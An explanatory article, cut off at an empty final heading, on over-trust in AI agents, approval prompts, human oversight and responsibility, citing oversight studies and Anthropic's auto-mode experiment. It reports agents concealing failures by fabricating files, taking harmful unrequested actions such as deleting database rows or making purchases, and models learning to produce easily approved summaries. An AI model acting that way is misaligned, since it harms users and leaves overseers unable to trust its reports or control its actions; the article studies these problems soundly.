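# Over-trust in AI agents, human intervention and responsibility for what agents do

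## What do over-trust, human intervention and responsibility mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions on other systems to reach a goal, with little direction along the way. Businesses and private users use agents for tasks such as fixing code, answering customers and making payments. An agent often works faster than anyone can check, so the usual safeguard is a person who approves, watches or stops it, and who then has to answer for the result. This safeguard depends on the person knowing when to doubt the agent. People who trust an agent more than its reliability warrants will approve actions they should have stopped. When harm follows, it can be hard to say whether the fault lies with them, the organisation that deployed the agent or the company that built it.

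In 1995, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who worked on early software agents, predicted that "people will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent", for example when an agent buys something its owner did not want. In the same *Wired* interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, she was also convinced that people would be unable to live without agents. Decades later, Maes was asked about the subject again for Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She was still optimistic, but thought engineers were neglecting the human side of the design and that misplaced confidence was leading users to trust answers they should not.

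In a hypothetical case, an employee of a small travel company tells an agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent treats any two bookings under the same surname for the same night as duplicates, finds 40, and prompts her to approve the cancellations. She clicks "approve". Eleven of the 40 were valid bookings made by different customers with the same surname, and some of those customers reach their hotels to find no room.

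### What separates an agent from a chatbot

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is stricter. It counts a system as an autonomous agent if a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) keeps state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person's approval at each step. Chatbots don't qualify because they lack the tools and the lasting state.

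The same product can fall on either side of that line, depending on what its user has switched on. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the Google login, or supplies access tokens to a tool that runs code. Credentials like these let a system act as well as advise. A chatbot with no access to the travel company's system could have listed the same 40 supposed duplicates, but its mistake would have had no effect until somebody acted on it. The agent could cancel them itself because someone at the company had given it a login with that right.

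When an agent acts in a sequence of steps, a mistake in one step can grow in the next. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure early in a supply-chain task, so that later steps order far too much or too little stock. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent with read-only access cannot cancel a booking, even if it has great freedom in how it searches. If an agent can cancel anything but must ask at every step, its safety depends on the answers it gets.

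Several parties are involved in an agent's action. The developer builds the model or the agent, which may come from separate companies. The deployer, here the travel company, puts the agent into service. The user gives it a task, and the overseer's job is to check or stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, divides the work of limiting an agent's permissions between agent developers and deployers. Developers should tie permissions to the current task, while deployers should fit them to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation.

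*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, so an agent's user can be another AI system. If a chatbot passes a medical question on to a specialist agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user, and the person who typed the question may not know that the second agent exists.

When the user is a person, that person is often also the overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents blur the two roles by asking their own users for approval as they work. The employee at the travel company wanted the duplicates gone, and her click both moved her task along and served as the company's check on it.

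### Trust, reliance and getting the amount right

Trust is what a person believes and expects of a system, while reliance is acting on the system's output without checking it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape that attitude, and the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it. Motives other than trust can also encourage reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them.

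In the laboratory, the trust people report in automation can differ from how much they depend on it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked participants to identify colours with the help of an automated aid. For one group the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the trust they reported did not differ between the groups. Identifying colours is very different from supervising an agent with a company's login, but the result is a reason not to treat a questionnaire about trust as a record of what people do.

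Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, and under-trust means trusting it less than its reliability warrants. Lee and See, who call under-trust "distrust", treat both as poor calibration, a mismatch between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Relying heavily on an agent is therefore not necessarily over-trust. If the agent identified duplicates correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, an employee who approved its requests with little checking would be trusting it about as much as she should, at least where a mistake is easy to undo. If it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, as it was with 11 of 40 bookings, the same confidence would be over-trust.

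Both errors predate AI agents. Lee and See recount that the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. At the travel company, under-trust might mean that an employee redoes by hand every cancellation an agent makes, even though the agent has yet to make a mistake.

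The words "in the case at hand" matter because an agent is rarely equally good at everything. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. An agent might be nearly perfect at spotting two bookings with the same reference number but poor at telling two customers named Tan apart. A high overall success rate would then be good reason to approve the first kind of cancellation but very weak evidence about the second. Judging calibration directly also requires independent evidence of the system's performance, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) observes, and someone who started using an agent last week may have none.

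Reliance is easier to measure. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, reduces appropriate reliance to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The travel employee accepted all 29 correct cancellations and caught none of the 11 wrong ones. A colleague who refused the whole list would have caught all 11 wrong cancellations but also rejected the 29 correct ones. Each would score perfectly on one rate and zero on the other, so neither rate is enough alone.

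However, neither rate measures what people believed. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. An experiment that reports over-trust may have observed only that people accepted wrong answers. The same caution applies to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, because it can result from mental overload as well as from a high opinion of the machine.

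### Where a person can step in

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. People can oversee an agent before it starts, while it runs and after it has finished.

| Point of intervention | What the person does | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Decides which tools, accounts and actions the agent may use | Lets the agent flag duplicates but withholds the right to cancel |
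| Approving a plan | Reads the intended steps before the agent takes any of them | Sees the rule "same surname, same night" and corrects it |
| Approving an action | Answers a permission prompt, the agent's request for approval before it acts | Clicks "approve" on 40 cancellations |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work and pauses, redirects or stops the agent | Halts the run after noticing two different email addresses |
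| Reviewing afterwards | Examines the log or a batch of results and reverses what is still reversible | Restores the rooms that hotels have not yet resold |

A human is in the loop when the agent must wait for them to approve a plan or an action. A person who watches and can interrupt is on the loop, and the agent carries on unless they step in. If the overseer is distracted, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched keeps acting.

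According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the loosest, the agent completes its task without needing approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

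The points also differ in what they show the person. A plan would have shown the employee one faulty rule. The permission prompt showed her 40 names, most of which were duplicates, and she could have seen the fault only by opening the individual bookings. A later review would have had the best evidence, complaints from stranded customers, but by then some rooms were no longer available. IMDA therefore treats reversibility as a separate factor in judging risk. A meeting that an agent schedules wrongly is easy to move, whereas an email it sends to an outside party is hard to take back.

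### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for the lost rooms can mean several things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, which British research teams agreed in July 2023, uses the same four senses and adds a fifth, virtue. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022, later revised) describes virtue responsibility as a question of how trustworthy a person or organisation is.

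Causal responsibility concerns what brought the cancellations about. On the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, so it need not be the only cause or the most important one. The click, the agent's surname rule and the company's decision to give the agent cancellation rights all meet that test.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. In this case, it concerns whose job it was to check the list and who should have limited what the agent could cancel. Porter and colleagues add that a duty ought to be achievable with the support available, which matters if the company expected her to vet 40 bookings in a few seconds. They hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties.

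A person is morally responsible for harm, in the sense that can justify blame, only if they could have acted otherwise and foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. For the employee, the questions are whether she could have seen that the names belonged to different customers and whether it was careless of her not to look. When blame seems due but nobody meets these conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

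Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty under the law to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Here the question is who must pay for the customers' replacement rooms. Whoever must pay may have done nothing wrong, because the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility can fall even on a party that did nothing to cause the harm.

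Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and it can exist without fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but the parents may demand an explanation from him because he caused a kind of harm that every driver is obliged to guard against. He can clear himself of blame by showing that he took due care, which would make no difference under strict liability. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise answerability as a genuine form of moral responsibility. In the case of the bookings, the employee, her company and the agent's developer might each owe the stranded customers an explanation.

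People easily move from one sense of "responsibility" to another. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because readers strongly associate it with blame. At the travel company, this would mean going from "her click cancelled the rooms" to "she is to blame" without asking what the prompt had shown her or how long she had to read it.

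## Why do people trust agents more than the evidence warrants?

Psychologists were studying over-trust in machines, in places such as cockpits and industrial plants, long before AI agents existed. Much of what they found applies to someone approving an agent's requests. People have little reason to keep checking a machine that usually works, and as they check less, they know less about how well it is doing. AI agents make this worse because they describe their own work fluently and confidently, and do more of it than anyone can read.

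### Automation bias and complacency

Complacency means watching an automated system too little. Researchers had usually treated it and automation bias as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

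Agents put their users in that position almost by design, since people delegate tasks so that they can do something else. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The employee at the travel company might be answering the phone while her agent looks for duplicate bookings.

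Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they may follow bad advice because they miss the signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. In a randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Only the effect of attitude points to trust, because someone who leaves an error alone to avoid the effort of fixing it may not think highly of the system.

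### Rare faults and clean records

People also stop checking because they so seldom find a problem. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A failure can make people attentive again, though perhaps not for long. In an experiment that followed the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks each. For each task, a coding agent wrote code that was correct, had a hidden defect or visibly failed its tests. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the drop is suggestive at best.

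A clean record justifies some trust, but less than people might expect. Suppose the travel employee has approved 300 requests and none did any harm. If a fraction *p* of the agent's requests is harmful, and requests are independent of one another, the chance of 300 harmless requests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p*, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of approvals, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 approvals, the bound is about 1%. At 100 prompts a day, the employee built up her record in three days, and the agent could still be requesting one harmful action a day.

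The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but showing that takes a long time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 harmless approvals, or 150 days at the same pace, and the agent and its tasks would have to stay much the same throughout.

The calculation also depends on her noticing any harm. If on Monday she wrongly approved cancelling a stay three weeks away, her record would still look clean on Friday. An overseer who barely looks at the prompts gets through them faster and is less likely to spot a mistake than one who checks them, so inattention can make her more confident.

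### Fading skills and awareness

When a machine takes over routine work, people get less practice at the work they will have to do when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this among other problems in industrial plants, and argued that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Operators still have to monitor the automatic system and may have to take over from it, which requires skill at the controls and the ability to diagnose the fault. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a reliable system may be out of practice when it fails.

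People who oversee agents need to know the work, though they seldom need manual skill. An employee who handles bookings herself learns that two unrelated customers named Tan can easily book for the same night. After a year of leaving bookings to an agent, she might not think of this, and a new colleague might never have learned it. A graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

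People who trust a system more also seem to have less situation awareness, meaning they perceive and understand less of what matters in their surroundings. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (Titah, 2024), in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes two studies of what influences drivers' decisions to take back control from a self-driving system. In the first, the more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over if something went wrong. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when operating such a vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to step in.

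This is an association, so it can't show that trust made the drivers inattentive. Inattentive drivers may have noticed fewer of the faults that would have lowered their trust. Driving also differs from overseeing an agent because a driver can look up and see the road, whereas an agent's user often has only the text the agent produces.

The closest evidence about agents comes from interviews with 17 developers experienced with coding agents, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Some found they understood an agent's code only superficially because they had not written it. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite some time working out how the code fitted together.

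### Fluent output and confident self-reports

People often hesitate when they are unsure of an answer, but large language models can state invented facts as fluently and assertively as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this confident style for reliability, especially when an answer has citations and a tidy structure. Models also tend to agree with their users, which gives people less reason to check. Most of this research concerns chatbots rather than agents.

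An agent may also describe its own work, with a plan at the start, a running account of its reasoning and a summary at the end. These are far quicker to read than the work itself, and the developers in Dhanorkar's study often treated them as evidence of what the agent had done. Thirteen of the 17 developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so their habits may partly reflect one employer.

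Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. One reviewed finished work by looking at the plan and did not care what the agent had done in between. Another settled the product requirements, the technical specification and a full implementation plan before the agent wrote any code, assuming it would follow them. But a plan only records what the agent was going to do, so reading it afterward doesn't show whether the agent departed from it.

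The agent's explanations have a similar weakness. One developer said that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, but so confidently that the errors did not show. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or substituting one source for another without saying so, so such an agent's summary is a poor way to find out whether it failed.

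Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. Several pointed out that this can work if the tests are good, but a test covers only what its author thought of, and sometimes the agent wrote the tests too. The instructions in Dissanayake's experiment warned participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, but one participant still assumed the code was correct once it had passed those checks and the participant's own test cases.

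Other developers skimmed the agent's output and reasoning for anything that looked out of place, or trusted the agent because they did not know the subject. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but agents built on similar models can make the same mistake.

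One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a job too large to do in full, rather than laziness. Their interviews show how developers reason about checking, but not how often a shortcut let an error through.

### More activity than anyone can read

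A person following an agent closely would have to check its reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other components. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate all this quickly and spread it across components that can change or disappear. Correcting a mistake adds to this work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

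Most of these developers rarely watched their agents work. They looked for rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They also tended to give agents small tasks, which made close monitoring easier to skip. Skipping it would be riskier with an agent that works for hours on a large task.

This volume can lead people to approve an agent's work without trusting the agent much. Ibrahim and colleagues describe attention as a limited budget. When a task exceeds that budget, people may accept a model's output without properly checking it, even if they are not particularly inclined to trust it. An employer who sees only a long list of approvals cannot tell whether the overseer was convinced or had run out of time.

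### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues connect these mechanisms. They argue that someone has to supervise agents as they run, because agents can do damaging or irreversible things that nobody foresaw in testing. Supervision takes concentration, judgement and knowledge of the task. But using agents gives people less practice in all three, so they become worse at supervising the longer they do it.

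The paper also describes a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves quickly, and may accept an explanation because it reads well. If developers count such approvals as successes when they train the next model, the model will learn to produce whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Overseers then see even fewer warning signs. Developers could cause this unintentionally by measuring approval rather than whether the work was well checked.

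The steps rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Users have to pursue their own task and check the agent at the same time | Product documentation, interviews with developers | Agents |
| Under this load they fall back on shortcuts | Interviews with developers, research on fast and slow thinking | Agents, and human reasoning in general |
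| People who mostly watch lose situation awareness | Research on operators of automated systems | Older automation |
| Skills and critical thinking decline with extended use | Studies of endoscopists and of people writing essays | Medical AI and chatbots |
| Hasty approvals train agents to be easier to approve | Research on models that flatter their users | Chatbots |

The evidence about agents is therefore best for the early steps, but even there it is not fully independent, because Passi is an author of both the argument and the developer study. For lasting decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from settings other than the oversight of agents. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI, and a study by Kosmyna and colleagues that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language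 model.

In Dissanayake's experiment, skilled programmers were better at finding hidden defects than beginners, which supports the premise that an overseer who loses skill will miss more. But participants who said they had more experience with agents did no worse than the others. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the session, after seeing their results from the first, which suggests that overseers can get better when they learn what they missed. With 36 people in a single session, however, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual decline in skill.

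The damage to people's skills may come from overseeing agents or from no longer doing the work themselves, and most of the evidence for the argument cannot distinguish between the two. Much of the evidence on skill concerns people who let AI do part of their work. A developer who delegates code and then approves it is both overseeing an agent and writing less code. A full-time reviewer who still writes code every week might keep the relevant skills, and might even become a better judge of agents with practice.

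Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine judge the results it returns, whereas users of an agent authorise actions partway through a plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. That is a good reason to doubt that people will adapt quickly, though it does not show that overseers will get worse in the meantime.

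Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because using an explanation takes the same attention and judgement as overseeing the agent, and the explanation may itself be wrong. They also say nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on users' preferences could reward the very outputs that make overseers less watchful. They note a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a sign that human feedback is becoming less of a corrective. However, that shift would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because tired people's approvals would have less influence on training.

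### When is it rational to skip a check?

Someone who approves an agent's prompts without checking them does not necessarily trust it too much. Checking takes time and most prompts are harmless, so some checks aren't worth doing. Dissanayake's interviewees described their own habits in similar terms, saying they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or the agent had been doing well.

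Overseers often have a sound financial reason to approve an agent's actions without checking them. If a check takes 20 seconds and the overseer's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs 33 cents. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 of the actions they are asked to approve is harmful, and that a check always catches it. A check then saves 10 cents on average if a harmful action would cause a $500 loss, and $10 if it would cause a $50,000 loss. The break-even point is a loss of about $1,700. At 100 approval prompts a day, checking everything would take a little over half an hour, and whether that is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much damage the agent could do.

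So the objection holds for the $500 loss. A user who knows the odds and skips the check is relying on the agent without over-trusting it. With $50,000 at stake, skipping the check is a bad decision, even though the agent is just as reliable. It is also over-trust if she skipped the check because she thought the agent would not make such a mistake, but only carelessness if she knew the odds and couldn't be bothered.

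However, users seldom know the harm rate. After 300 harmless approvals, it could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, checking a $500 action would save $5 on average, 15 times the cost of the check, and checking would be worthwhile for any potential loss above about $33. An employee who assumes after three days that the rate is 1 in 5,000 is trusting the agent more than her evidence warrants, even if the rate later turns out to be that low. Checks also miss some harmful actions. If a 20-second check catches only half of them, the break-even loss at a rate of 1 in 5,000 doubles to about $3,300.

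Dissanayake's participants were often confident in code they had barely checked. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence did not fall significantly after they saw their first-round results. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so saving time probably explains some of the light checking. It does not explain the confidence, because people who skipped checks only to save time should have been unsure about the result.

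The calculation also treats the time spent checking and the harm from missed errors as if they fell on the same person. At the travel company, the employee spends the 20 seconds, but it is the customers who lose their rooms. Skipping the check may make sense for her even when it does more harm than good overall, and persuading her to trust the agent less would not change that.

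## How well do people check what agents do?

People often fail to stop harmful or faulty actions that researchers plant in an agent's work, though how often varies widely. In the largest experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. In a smaller one, people supervising a simulated personal assistant blocked about three in five actions that went beyond its task. Records of everyday use cover far more people than either experiment, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the approved actions users should have refused.

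### What an approval rate can show

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked all users by default for permission to run a command or change a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. About 62% of users have either worked with the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything through, such as those that approve every Python program.

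Many users may well click reflexively, and Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that they do. But an approval rate alone can't establish this, because it doesn't measure whether people refuse the harmful requests. Suppose that two employees of the travel company each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful. One refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests that she misjudges. The other approves all 10 and refuses 30 harmless requests. Both approve 97% of their prompts.

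Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful prompts that an overseer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Her approval rate is (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*), so catching more harmful actions can lower it by at most *h*. If 1% of prompts are harmful and she refuses 2% of the harmless ones, she approves 97% of all prompts when she catches every harmful action and 98% when she catches none. If only 1 prompt in 5,000 is harmful, the difference is about 0.02 percentage points.

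Nobody has published the true value of *h*, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, gives a rough clue. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible. These include emails to customers, most of which are presumably wanted. Permission prompts probably involve riskier actions than average, since Claude Code asks about commands and file changes but not about every step. A careful overseer might still approve 97% or more of the prompts.

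Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That is likely part of the explanation, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects it may simply prefer another approach.

A long run of approvals is also weak evidence of what a user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference.

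Sometimes the approval prompt itself is inadequate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, which partly overlap with the 80, the prompts gave users too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so an overseer could read the whole prompt and still miss the danger.

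### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch harmful requests, researchers need to know in advance which requests are harmful. For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

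The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic tried the same commands on auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

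| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table shows that testers rarely caught what auto mode missed. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They mostly caught commands that auto mode also blocked, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, six is a small number, and these testers were answering every prompt. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

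The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not their own and a mistake would not have harmed them. Some may have approved a command that they would have stopped on their own computer. But other parts of the design should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work may look as ordinary as setup.py. It is hard to tell which of these influences was larger.

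The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap, so the fall could also have another cause. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain auto mode's result, because auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic's own traffic. It cannot explain the testers' low score, because it could only have raised that score.

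Anthropic also looked at real work, where users did have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably worse than most.

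In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who has no part in the product, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. He also noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

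### When bad actions are common

People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were frequent and the prompts described them in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Of the 113 participants, 34 had to allow or deny every action themselves, and the rest used other permission systems.

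Those 34 participants blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. They allowed 94% of the actions that the day's tasks required, so they were telling the two kinds apart, not just refusing a lot. The share of overreach blocked rises to about two-thirds without one item, in which the assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm a flight and 30 of the 34 let it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would have welcomed it.

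Several differences could explain why they outperformed Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which named the data, person or sum of money involved, and judging a purchase takes no technical knowledge. More than a third of their prompts also involved an unwanted action, which gave them reason to keep reading, whereas the testers saw one danger in a whole session. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered. Harmful requests are probably rare in everyday use, so the testers' situation was more realistic in that respect.

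People can check diligently and still miss a fault hidden in the work itself. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in 5 of those they failed to see what it meant.

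In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time but fixed the one in another task only 8% of the time, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants spent 10.8 minutes per task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

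The travel employee could have made the same kind of mistake with her 40 cancellations. If she had checked that each pair of bookings shared a surname and a night, every pair would have passed, because the agent had followed its rule and the rule itself was wrong.

### What data an agent may share

Agents also ask to use personal information, and it is difficult to know what information a task needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 205 people in the United States, 203 of whom gave valid responses, trained an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with the tools the assistant would use. They could agree or refuse, either permanently or only once. In five of the questions, the data to be shared included items the task did not require.

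The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns, because earlier research had found that this makes people more cautious. Every question about permissions also included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Even so, no participant gave the right permission for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of types. Participants shared too much far more often than too little.

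Participants had also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need, and their choices help explain the errors. They shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged them necessary, and still more than a third of the time when they had judged them correctly. A general warning to be careful is of limited use to people who are mistaken about what booking a flight requires.

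The scenarios were imaginary, with no real data at risk, and many of the errors were small. Participants were most willing to share information that mattered little. They overshared the name of a workspace in the messaging tool Slack in 89% of cases, but withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task needed it. The 18.7% figure shows how rarely people match permissions exactly to a task, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would expose themselves to serious harm.

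### Watching an agent use the web

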